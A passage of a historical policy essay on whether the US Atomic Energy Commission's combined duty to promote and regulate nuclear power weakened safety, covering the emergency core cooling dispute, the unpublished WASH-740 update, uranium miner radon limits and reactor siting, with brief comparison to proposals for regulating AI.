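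A regulator responsible only for safety is blamed for a radiation release, but not for a plant that was never built or for the harm done by the coal plant that ran instead. Devanney describes asking a group of Indonesian regulators to weigh the hazards of nuclear power against those of coal. One of them replied that coal was not his concern, because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible. Devanney thinks the man was honest but had a badly designed job. Devanney would prefer a market in which companies pay fixed compensation for harm. But if a government insists on having an agency decide, he wants that agency to be responsible both for providing the power and for setting the level of safety.

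Devanney's evidence comes from three countries. He says the AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and harmed no member of the public. In France during the 1970s, the safety service was part of the Ministry of Industry, and the state utility in effect set its own standards. Japan put its regulator under the ministry responsible for energy supply and built some 60 reactors in an average of less than four years each. All three countries later created regulators concerned only with safety, and he thinks stagnation was bound to follow.

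Japan is the weakest of Devanney's examples. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 happened under the arrangement he recommends, and the Japanese regulator's double role is one reason critics of combined agencies are so confident. France is a better example. It shows that a country can build reactors quickly without an independent regulator, but not that independence halted construction. By his own account, the last stage of French separation came in 2006, after the country had almost entirely replaced fossil fuels in its electricity supply and most of the construction was over.

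There is also a safety argument for the combined agency, which the AEC's own officials believed. They knew that a bad accident could destroy the nuclear industry or set it back for many years, so an agency that wanted the industry to grow had a strong reason to prevent one. The argument is serious, since a regulator with no interest in the industry would lose less from its collapse. But a delayed permit brings complaints from a company and its friends in Congress within weeks, while an accident is unlikely in any given year and may come long after the commissioners who approved the plant have left office. For the argument to hold, the AEC would have had to take the distant risk of an accident as seriously as the immediate complaints.

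Expertise is the other advantage of a single agency. Carrigan and Poole say that combining missions lets staff share information and avoid duplicating work or fighting over territory. Congress made a similar argument for a single agency in 1954. But agencies often try to reduce conflict between their missions by keeping the two staffs apart, and Carrigan and Poole warn that even informal divisions can lose these benefits. When the AEC moved its regulators away from headquarters in 1963, it may have given up much of the day-to-day contact that Devanney's argument depends on.

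Rod Adams, a former Navy officer who runs the pro-nuclear site Atomic Insights, agrees with Devanney about the NRC. He complains that the law does not let the agency consider the danger of having too little energy, or the likelihood that blocking a nuclear plant will keep a dirty 1950s coal plant running. Adams also offers a political explanation of the breakup. He thinks people who wanted to protect the market for fossil fuels did at least as much to slow nuclear power as the left did.

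Adams supports this by quoting James Everett Katz's 1984 book *Congress and National Energy Policy*, which says that the energy research agency, ERDA, had to satisfy four groups. The nuclear establishment wanted to develop reactors of every kind, and energy planners wanted one body to set long-range research goals. Opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate safety agency, and supporters of coal, solar and oil wanted research money for their own fuels. Adams supposes that the last three groups held many meetings to agree on the law. The passages show rivals competing for research funds and complaining about the attention given to nuclear power, but they are not evidence of a plan to stop reactors. ERDA would be an odd result of such a plan, since it began with most of the AEC's money and staff.

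In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that with artificial intelligence the United States again faces a rival power and a disruptive technology. They say it again needs clear, central federal rules that encourage commercial development. Their model is the 1954 Act, with its single federal regulator, which they credit with letting the country lead safely in both civilian and military uses of nuclear technology.

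Their argument supports Devanney less than it first appears to. They say that the framework of 1954 has guided American nuclear development "ever since", which includes the decades after Congress took promotion away from the regulator. They praise central authority over the whole industry, and the NRC kept that authority for civilian reactors. Someone could agree with their whole case for one federal regulator and still want it only to regulate.

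### Money, research, records and courts

Carrigan and Poole argue generally against putting too much faith in an agency's structure. Even if a law protects an agency's heads from dismissal, gives them fixed terms and requires members of both parties, the agency may still depend on politicians. Congress can influence it through its budget, for example. Experts who know more than the legislators overseeing them can gain considerable freedom even without such protections.

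The clearest evidence comes from central banks, because inflation is much easier to measure than safety. Countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but Carrigan and Poole cite work showing that, in developed countries, inflation was often low before the government made the bank more independent. Public dislike of inflation may have produced both the low inflation and the independence. Similarly, the AEC's budget for regulation had already grown a lot before Nixon proposed a new agency, so the pressure that led to the split may have been changing the AEC as well. Simply comparing nuclear safety before and after 1975 therefore risks crediting the new agency with improvements that were already under way.

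Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which collected the government's oil revenue and also regulated the safety of offshore drilling. Its creation in 1982 was widely approved, and politicians praised it until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when they blamed its conflicting duties and split it into three. Carrigan found that the conflict was only part of the explanation. Congress wanted more domestic oil and more revenue, and the agency had learned in the 1990s, when Congress almost abolished it, that it had to deliver both to survive. Moving the inspectors to another office would not have changed what Congress wanted. He also warns that a reorganised agency may do no better than the old one.

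The NRC's early record gives this view some support. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), Congress's auditors at the GAO found the new agency slow, indecisive and cautious, and thought poor leadership was the main reason. They also found that it relied too heavily on the AEC's policies and procedures. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) likewise traces much of the NRC's regulatory apparatus to the old AEC division. An independent agency with the same people and procedures could easily go on working as before. Still, the auditors thought structure mattered. They concluded that a single administrator would lead better than five commissioners, at the risk of sudden policy changes whenever the administrator changed. *Nuclear regulation*, a study of the NRC, criticized diffuse responsibility for safety, a failure to make hard decisions about risk, and poor economic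 incentives.

The political scientist Robert Duffy, in *Nuclear Politics in America*, describes early nuclear policy as the work of a "subgovernment", a small group of officials, legislators and companies who settle policy among themselves, and explains how it changed through developments in Congress, the executive and the courts. On this account, the AEC's dual mandate by itself mattered less than how few people outside the group could challenge it. The historian Brian Balogh (1994), in *Chain Reaction*, uses the AEC's internal memoranda to explain why American experts lost some of their political authority in the 1970s. He rejects the common explanation that the public had turned against intellectuals. An agency can lose this kind of authority whatever its legal form.

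Outsiders needed technical evidence to challenge the AEC effectively. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts how citizen groups feared a catastrophic accident but could not find a respectable technical basis for the fear. In licensing hearings they had to argue about lesser matters, such as the small amounts of radioactivity that reactors released in normal operation. A separate regulator that kept its studies to itself would not have solved this problem.

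The Senate committee's bill required the new commission to give existing technical reports to anyone taking part in a licensing case and to respond to good-faith requests for new studies. People who were refused could appeal directly to a federal court. Companies would have to report defects, and the commission would have to tell the public about abnormal events at nuclear plants within five days of learning of them. Carrigan and Poole call this general approach "fire-alarm oversight". Congress gives outsiders the means to raise an alarm instead of constantly inspecting the agency itself, as it did when environmental groups gained the right to sue agencies that had not properly studied the effects of their decisions.

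The weakness of this view is that money and research are hard to separate from structure. The AEC could have let its regulators run their own safety research at any time, but they got control of it only when Congress created a new agency. In 2014, the NRC counted its research office and research budget among the ways the 1974 law made it independent. Commissioners who also ran a large development programme might never have given up those resources.

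### The points in dispute

The most basic disagreement is about whether promotion made the AEC less careful. Devanney argues that its plants hurt nobody, but that is weak evidence on its own, because a few dozen plants could run for years with inadequate safety systems before one of them failed badly. Individual disputes are better evidence, especially those in which the AEC's own scientists or advisers wanted something stricter and the commissioners or the development staff resisted. If such cases are few or minor, the Senate committee's argument is much weaker. If they are common, the question is whether the dual mandate itself caused them or the weakness of the people who might have objected.

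Even if the AEC handled safety badly because of its mixed duties, splitting the agency may not have improved safety, because the NRC hired the same people. Showing that the split helped would require finding changes after 1975 that the new structure made possible and that rising budgets, court decisions and experience with accidents would not have produced anyway.

Devanney and Adams also believe that separation slowed nuclear power. That would be true only if the split itself increased costs and delays, rather than construction problems, falling demand for electricity or rules the AEC had already written. According to the NRC, both the industry and antinuclear activists greeted the new agency with enthusiasm, though for different reasons, which counts a little against this view. Companies with reactors to sell evidently did not expect a regulator concerned only with safety to ruin them,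 although they may have been wrong.

Finally, people who accept the same account of the AEC could disagree about AI, and those who have borrowed from nuclear history have already chosen different models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI, while the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Congress created the NRC to regulate without promoting. The IAEA's statute requires it both to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to check that countries do not divert it to weapons. De La Bruyère and Picarsic prefer the framework that gave the AEC its dual mandate. Which model is the best guide depends partly on how closely the government's position in AI, as a funder, customer, promoter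 and possible regulator, resembles the AEC's position in nuclear power.

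## The dispute over emergency core cooling

The dispute over emergency core cooling is a good test of whether promoting nuclear power weakened the AEC's judgment about safety, because many of the doubts came from its own advisers and laboratories. An emergency core cooling system (ECCS) is a backup that floods a reactor core if it loses its normal cooling water. By the late 1960s the AEC's case for the safety of large reactors depended on these systems, but nobody had tried one on a working reactor during a serious accident. The AEC division that developed new reactors also controlled the funding for research into whether the systems worked.

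### Why a reactor can melt after it shuts down

If a large pipe breaks in a power reactor, the cooling water can rush out and leave the core to overheat within seconds. Control rods then stop the uranium atoms from splitting, but the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at up to 7 per cent of the power the reactor was producing before the shutdown. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is up to about 210 megawatts, which is enough to melt the core if no new water arrives.

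The fuel sits in thin zirconium tubes called cladding. Zirconium melts at about 3,600 °F, but the cladding can fail well below that temperature because hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, produces hydrogen that can burn or explode, and makes the metal brittle. Brittle tubes can shatter and let the fuel collapse into a mass that water cannot flow through, so the core could melt even after emergency water arrives. Regulators therefore limit both the temperature of the cladding and how much of it may react with steam, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers No. 13* (2011) explains.

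Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. Larger reactors made that doubtful, because their cores produced more decay heat and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel around the core and then through the concrete floor beneath it, which engineers called the "China syndrome". It might also set off a steam or chemical explosion. Once engineers could no longer count on the building, they had to rely on emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

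### Warnings inside the AEC

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had been unhappy with the agency's safety research for years. By 1963 one of its members, Theos Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the programme was about ten years behind the times. In 1965 the AEC set up a committee of its research and regulatory officials to coordinate the work. According to Walker, it met fourteen times between August and November without deciding which experiments should come first or how much say the regulators should have.

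The question became urgent in the summer of 1966, when the advisory committee reviewed plans for a third reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a second at Indian Point, New York. The new Indian Point reactor would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much as the first. Committee members asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had a reliable way to contain it. General Electric agreed to add a system for flooding the core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not claim the design was proven.

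The committee decided to approve both reactors with better emergency cooling and to send AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg a letter calling for vigorous research and new designs within two years. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. They feared it "might lead to misunderstanding by the public", and Seaborg worried that it would harm the industry. Some committee members protested because they had approved the reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. The others agreed to wait after Seaborg offered to set up a task force.

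William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Their report, published in October 1967, was the first official acknowledgment that a loss-of-coolant accident might break open the containment building. They still judged existing emergency cooling adequate, which the AEC's regulatory staff thought too optimistic. The AEC issued a press release that mentioned none of the findings and withdrew the report's publication number, which made copies harder to get.

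In both cases, concern for the industry's reputation limited what the public learned. The cases are weaker evidence that the AEC approved reactors it should have rejected, because the advisory committee had voted for both.

### Who controlled the research money

The obvious way to settle the matter was to cut off the cooling water to a real reactor and see whether the emergency system could save the core. The AEC had been planning such an experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), since the early 1960s. Engineers would deliberately cause an accident in a small reactor, producing 50 megawatts of heat, at the AEC's testing station in Idaho. The AEC first hoped to have LOFT ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it did not expect to run the main tests until late 1974.

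The Division of Reactor Development and Technology, under Milton Shaw, was responsible for safety research. Its main job was to develop new kinds of reactor, above all the fast breeder, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted quickly. When the Bureau of the Budget refused to increase the AEC's safety research funds, Shaw cut safety research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were building and spent more on breeder safety. Annual spending on water-cooled reactor safety research fell from over $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while spending on breeder safety research reached $7 million in fiscal 1970.

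The regulators needed the results but did not control how Shaw spent the money. His division ignored their requests for a study of reactor designs that could survive a melted core, and they complained that it did not always tell them what projects would cost or when the work would be finished. Walker could not establish how strongly the regulators objected to the cuts, but he thinks protests would have been futile because the commissioners supported Shaw.

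The breeder was only one cause of the delay. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor for LOFT, managed the project badly. In 1967 the AEC redesigned the experiment to concentrate on emergency cooling, which nearly stopped construction for two years. Shaw insisted that the test reactor meet strict quality standards, which Phillips thought made little sense for a reactor built for accident tests. The AEC asked manufacturers to pay for more of the research, but they replied that their designs were already safe enough.

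The Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC needed to spend more on safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. An independent regulator would have had to answer the same question, but without a breeder programme competing for the money or commissioners committed to building breeder reactors.

### The Idaho tests

In November and December 1970, while LOFT was still unfinished, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments in preparation for it. Their model had a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and was heated with electricity instead of nuclear fuel. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High-pressure steam held back the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. Their preliminary report in February 1971 described "little or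 no cooling by the emergency coolant".

The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. It had a single loop of pipe, while commercial reactors had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer ways to reach the core. But nobody had predicted the result, so engineers' methods for predicting how real systems would behave might also be wrong. One of the scientists said they felt fairly sure they could flood a real core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have."

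Harold Price, the Director of Regulation, gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former chairman of the advisory committee. Hanauer learned that researchers had dismantled the test model to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve people working on support for LOFT were about to lose their jobs. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

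Oak Ridge also found that the cladding tubes might swell by over 100 per cent in an accident and block the flow of water. Manufacturers had said they would swell by no more than 60 per cent. Manufacturers had also said the cladding would hold up as long as the core stayed below 2,700 °F, but in the Oak Ridge tests it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F and after thirty-five minutes at 1,950 °F.

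The AEC tried to keep all this inside the agency and did not tell the Joint Committee, although the law required it to keep the committee fully informed. Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho, and Seaborg then hurriedly wrote to the chairman. The *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page on 26 May 1971. Seaborg asked the White House budget office to restore research money "on a crash basis" and got $2 million. One of his senior officials thought the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

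### The interim criteria

On 19 June 1971 the AEC announced interim criteria for emergency cooling, which took effect when it published them ten days later. Companies had to show that in a loss-of-coolant accident the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300 °F, that no more than 1 per cent of it would react with water or steam, and that the system would cool it before it became brittle. Because of the Idaho tests, they also had to assume that emergency water would bypass the core while the reactor was losing its normal coolant. Some plants would have to reduce their power to comply, including two Florida reactors by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent.

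The AEC issued the criteria before Hanauer's task force had finished, largely to spare the industry delay and uncertainty. Walker concludes that it hurried mainly for political reasons. The AEC had more than fifty plant applications under review, and several parts of the country were short of electricity. Members of the licensing boards were about to meet, and the AEC wanted them to feel able to approve plants. The Joint Committee was opening hearings on slow licensing on 22 June, and President Nixon had endorsed the breeder on 4 June, so the White House was worried about the AEC's credibility.

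The timing of the criteria is more damaging to the AEC than their content. The 2,300-degree limit was 400 degrees below the one that manufacturers had defended, and Shaw complained that the rules were too cautious. But William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted the limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. He was supported by the Oak Ridge results, which showed that lower temperatures could also make cladding brittle if they lasted long enough.

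The AEC's experts had a serious defence. They assumed that the largest pipe would break completely and that no emergency water would arrive during the first rush of escaping coolant, although engineers on all sides thought such an accident very unlikely. Other experiments, including tests of the sprays that cooled the core from above, had matched predictions. Companies had also improved their emergency systems since 1966. The regulatory staff took the failed tests seriously but believed that these precautions left enough margin until researchers had better data, and the AEC could order plants to run at lower power. Critics often left out these points, but the AEC had made its assurances harder to believe by hiding the test results.

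### The hearing

The interim criteria did not end the argument. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists said that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. On 26 November the AEC announced a public hearing on whether to change the criteria or make them permanent. A few weeks later, the licensing board for the second Indian Point reactor said it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

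The hearing ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973 and was in session for about six months of that time. According to Ford and Kendall's (1974) critique of the proceedings, the participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied the coalition's technical case. All the members of the board that heard the evidence were AEC employees.

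The advisory committee, which had raised the issue in 1966, was reluctant to take part. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), it told the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that the public should receive its advice only through written consensus reports. Such reports could easily leave out disagreements like the one over the 1966 letter. In September the citizens' groups asked the board to issue an order to the committee, and the committee answered their questions in writing the next month.

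Scientists from the AEC's own laboratories did testify, and some contradicted its policy. Ford recounts that the challengers began without knowing that anyone in the nuclear community agreed with them, and were surprised by how many people at Oak Ridge and the Idaho station did. In 1973 Ralph Nader and others sued to stop plants licensed under the interim criteria from operating. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), they argued that the AEC had ignored both its advisory committee and the heads of its emergency cooling research. Lawsuits can overstate a case, but Cottrell had already made much the same point in his letter to the AEC.

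Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, pressed the AEC on reactor safety and lost his post in 1973. He later recalled Chet Holifield telling him that if he was worried about the safety of reactors, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg also disagreed with Washington about breeder reactors, favouring a different kind from the one Shaw was developing. A writer on the blog Energy from Thorium, whose father worked with the safety researcher George Parker, says that Shaw regarded further safety research as a waste of time and tried to push Parker out of the field. This family recollection is much weaker evidence than the budget figures.

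In the spring of 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, who had succeeded Schlesinger as chairman, moved safety research from Shaw's division to a new one headed by Herbert Kouts, another former chairman of the advisory committee. Shaw resigned soon afterwards. The AEC separated safety research from reactor development before Nixon proposed to break up the agency, but only after more than a year of public hearings. The separation was incomplete because the new division still reported to the general manager, not to the regulators.

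### What the final criteria changed

In April 1973 the regulatory staff proposed lowering the temperature limit and adding a separate limit on how much the cladding could oxidise by reacting with steam. The staff based the proposal on data about when cladding becomes brittle, as set out in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The commissioners adopted the final criteria in December.

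| Requirement | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final criteria, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300 °F (1,260 °C) | 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) |
| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No figure, but the system had to cool the cladding before it became brittle | 17 per cent of its thickness |
| Cladding reacting with water or steam across the whole core | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

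The 100-degree drop in the temperature limit was small, and the oxidation limit was probably the more important change. Half an hour at a moderate temperature can damage cladding as much as a few minutes at a much higher one, and a temperature limit alone does not account for this. The interim rule had tried to address the problem without a number, which the Union of Concerned Scientists had complained was too vague to mean anything. According to an Idaho National Laboratory study, *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis*, regulators used the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for their actual goal of keeping the core in a shape that water could cool.

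Later research has supported the lower temperature. The NRC has found that above 2,200 °F cladding becomes brittle after less oxidation, so the 17 per cent figure would no longer be safe. The AEC's critics were right that nobody yet understood the cladding well enough. Researchers have since discovered other ways it becomes brittle, and in 2014 the NRC proposed revising the rules to account for them, including the effect of hydrogen that the metal absorbs.

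Nader's group had also asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, arguing that the interim criteria were inadequate. The agency refused, and in May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). The judges found that the AEC had not acted arbitrarily and that the interim criteria were consistent with its general rule requiring "abundant" emergency cooling.

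### Whether the systems would have worked

Engineers still disagreed after the hearing. Leeper (1973), in *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?*, argued that computer simulations, checked against many experiments, gave good reason to think that emergency cooling would control an accident. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a study that found no computer program could adequately describe how water would flow through a reactor in abnormal conditions. The study also reported that many scientists and engineers working on reactor design thought the final criteria were excessively cautious. These views are compatible, since a regulator who cannot calculate exactly how an accident would unfold has good reason to assume the worst.

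LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, about four years later than the AEC had expected in 1970. The emergency water reached the core, and the cladding stayed far below the 2,200 °F limit. The cladding also stayed well below the limit in further tests over the next few years, some at higher power. LOFT was much smaller than a commercial reactor, so engineers still needed computer models to apply the results to full-sized plants. But the tests were much better than the Idaho experiments of 1970, and they suggest that emergency cooling would probably have coped with the accident the critics feared.

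The results support the technical judgment of the AEC's regulatory staff more than the agency's handling of the issue. When the AEC issued the interim criteria in 1971, it did not know how LOFT would turn out. Its own researchers were telling it that they could not measure the safety margin, and the experiment that could have measured it was years behind schedule in a division with other priorities.

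## Radiation limits, accident studies and the environment

The dispute over emergency cooling was one of many in which the AEC had to choose between protecting the public and helping the nuclear industry. In several, it kept bad news from the public or resisted a rule that would have cost the industry money. In others, its regulators refused what a utility wanted, so a fair judgment of the dual mandate has to account for both kinds of dispute.

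### The Fermi permit

In 1956 the AEC let a group of utilities start building the Enrico Fermi reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, although the agency's outside safety advisers doubted that the reactor would be safe there. Most reactors use water to slow down the neutrons that split uranium atoms. The Fermi reactor was a fast breeder, which keeps them fast so that spare neutrons can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Liquid sodium would carry away the heat, and sodium can burn or explode if it touches air or water. The AEC had been running a small breeder in Idaho since 1951, and part of its core melted during an experiment in November 1955.

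Mazuzan and Walker report that before the permit was approved, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote on 6 June 1956 that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". It wanted proof that the chain reaction would slow down by itself as the core heated up, because the reaction in the Idaho reactor had sometimes sped up instead. It also wanted evidence that the containment building would survive if melted fuel fell together and restarted the chain reaction. Its members disagreed about how likely further research was to settle these questions. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard engineer on the committee, put his own confidence at about 95 per cent and that of some colleagues as low as 50 per cent.

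The AEC's regulatory staff agreed that nobody yet knew enough to run the reactor safely, but expected the company to find the answers before it finished building. On 1 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit, three to one. Commissioner Harold Vance said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program".

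The AEC could defend granting the permit because the company needed a second licence to run the reactor, and the AEC intended to expand its breeder research, as its advisers had asked. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisory committee, told the other members a week later that he did not think the commissioners had gone against the committee's advice. At the meeting, Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted against the permit, had asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its mind, and he voted no after McCullough said it had not.

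Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, said he would ask Congress to consider splitting the AEC into a promotional agency and a regulator. Chet Holifield promised a bill to split it, and eighteen years later he sponsored the bill that did. Both men also had political reasons to attack the AEC, because the House had defeated Holifield's bill for government-built reactors nine days before the AEC announced the permit. Three labour unions then asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their case lasted until 1961, when the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC.

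In October 1966 a blockage cut off the sodium coolant to part of the Fermi reactor's core, and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured no one, but it was the kind of event the advisers had worried about ten years earlier.

### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

Before Congress voted on the Price-Anderson insurance scheme, the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it could do. Brookhaven's March 1957 report, known as WASH-740, estimated that the worst case would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. It put the chance of a major accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, but this was an educated guess because reactors had so little operating history.

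The scheme would stop covering new reactors in 1967 unless Congress extended it. At a hearing in 1964 Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the study first, and Commissioner James Ramey said yes. Walker recounts that Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, led the AEC's side of the work, and that some of his colleagues expected better results than in 1957 because safety equipment had improved. But reactors had also grown. The first study assumed a plant producing at most 200 megawatts of electricity, and the update assumed 1,000.

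Brookhaven's scientists refused to assume that the safety systems would work, because their job was to describe the worst accident that nobody could rule out. One estimate was 45,000 deaths, but they decided to leave out casualty figures, which they thought too uncertain and sure to cause alarm. They put property damage at $17 billion, and Kenneth Downes, who directed the project, told AEC officials that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

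AEC officials hoped that a very low probability of catastrophe would offset these figures. Beck asked the Planning Research Corporation to calculate the probability from 1,500 reactor-years of experience, the combined operating time of all the reactors. The company could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year. The record was too short to prove much more, because even if the true rate were one in 500, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. The company's experts believed that reactors were safer than this but had no data to show it.

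The AEC now needed a frightening worst case to persuade Congress that the industry still required government insurance, but it did not want to give that worst case to the coal industry or to people fighting reactors near their homes. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the reactor development division, warned that opponents would ignore any statement about how unlikely the accident was. Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the industry's trade association, whose chairman suggested sending Congress a short letter instead.

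Commissioner John Palfrey at first wanted to publish the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities because the risk was small enough for residents, while telling Congress that the risk was too large for the manufacturers. He thought withholding the study would make this look worse. He was overruled and went along. On 18 June 1965, after showing Holifield a draft, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that a major accident was very unlikely and acknowledged that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had estimated, but he gave no figures.

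Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". That October, in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study. By then Congress had extended the insurance for ten years. The AEC had also made an informal truce with the coal lobby, under which it would stop criticising coal plants for air pollution and the coal companies would stop raising reactor safety.

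The update mostly confirmed that a bigger reactor could do more damage if every safety system failed, so Walker does not think the AEC deprived engineers of any important discovery. He still concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear power "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". The strongest evidence is that the AEC let the industry read and comment on the drafts, then told a member of the public that there was no report.

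### Uranium miners and low-level radiation

Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products lodge in the lungs. In August 1963 the U.S. Public Health Service announced new findings on lung cancer deaths among uranium miners. Federal agencies then argued for years over how much radon to allow. According to Walker, the AEC tried to prevent a limit so strict that many mines would close and leave the nuclear industry short of fuel.

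The agencies measured exposure in "working level months", each roughly a month's work in air with a set concentration of radon's decay products. In July 1967 the Federal Radiation Council, which recommended exposure limits to the president, settled on 12 a year, subject to further review. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a compromise ruling in May 1971, almost eight years after the Public Health Service's announcement. The miners' exposure may be the most serious case against the AEC, because miners were already dying, whereas the reactor disputes concerned accidents that might never happen. It is also one of the hardest to blame on the AEC alone, since several agencies shared the decision.

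The dispute over low-level radiation began with a claim that most scientists rejected. Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, noticed that infant deaths in the United States had fallen quickly until about 1950 and more slowly after that. He blamed radioactive fallout from bomb tests for the difference, which he put at 375,000 deaths. The AEC answered that antibiotics and other medical advances had made the earlier fall unusually fast. Several scientists who often disagreed with the AEC also thought Sternglass was wrong. Two of them, Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, showed that his trend line, projected backwards, implied that less than a century earlier every American infant had died.

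The AEC hoped its own research would help refute Sternglass. In 1963 it had set up a programme at its Livermore laboratory in California to study how radiation affected people and the environment. John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had taken his doctorate under Seaborg, ran it. His colleague Arthur Tamplin examined the claim in 1969 and concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect at least a hundredfold. But Tamplin's estimate still attributed as many as 8,000 fetal deaths and 4,000 infant deaths to fallout.

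On 29 October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin went further and argued that radiation from nuclear power could cause 17,000 cancer deaths a year. They assumed that the whole population would receive the highest average dose that federal guidelines allowed. Nuclear plants exposed people to far less than that, but if plants could easily stay so far below the limit, the AEC had little reason to keep the limit where it was. Walker writes that neither the AEC nor the industry could convincingly show that low doses would not cause the deaths that the two men predicted.

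The AEC proposed tighter rules in June 1971, with numerical targets for limiting radioactive releases from new plants. Industry representatives thought the targets excessive, and some critics thought them too weak. The AEC was slow to concede that its limits might be too loose, but it had funded the research programme that produced its two best-known critics. An agency that wanted only favourable findings would not have recruited Gofman, who was warning by 1964 that radiation standards were "painfully uncertain".

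### Plants the AEC kept out

The AEC did turn down the industry on some questions where a lot of money was at stake. Utilities wanted reactors close to their customers, because long transmission lines cost money. In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build one at Ravenswood, in New York City. The plan met strong local opposition at a public meeting in February 1963, and the company withdrew the application in January 1964. After that the AEC's regulatory staff followed an informal rule against reactors in big cities, despite bitter complaints from utilities. The commissioners never made the rule official policy, and the staff approved some plants in suburbs.

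Earthquake risk ended two more projects, both on the California coast. Pacific Gas and Electric applied at the end of 1962 to build a plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Interior Secretary Stewart Udall told the AEC in May 1963 that the site was "reason for grave concern", and the company withdrew in October 1964. The Los Angeles city utility planned another plant at Malibu. The commissioners upheld their licensing board's decision on it in March 1967, and the plant was never built. Walker credits the AEC with stopping both plants by demanding strict precautions against earthquakes. Outsiders deserve some of the credit, at least for Bodega Bay, where Pesonen's campaign and Udall were both pressing the AEC to refuse.

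The dispute over pressure vessels is better evidence of the regulators' independence, because few people outside the industry were paying attention. If the steel vessel around the core burst, nothing would hold the emergency cooling water around the fuel, so engineers had to make a rupture almost impossible. After the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to the AEC about the vessels' reliability in November 1965, the regulatory staff imposed stricter requirements over the objections of manufacturers and utilities. Despite industry complaints, the AEC also judged designs by their worst possible accidents and created a panel in 1969 to hear appeals from licensing boards.

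Some in the industry thought the AEC was impossible to please. In a 1970 speech, G. O. Wessenauer, who had managed power for the Tennessee Valley Authority, made this point by describing an ideal nuclear site with contradictory features. Most important, it would be next door to a large city, but it would also lie in an endless empty desert with no record of earthquakes, hurricanes or floods, and have plenty of very cold water that flowed nowhere and held no fish.

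### The river at Vernon

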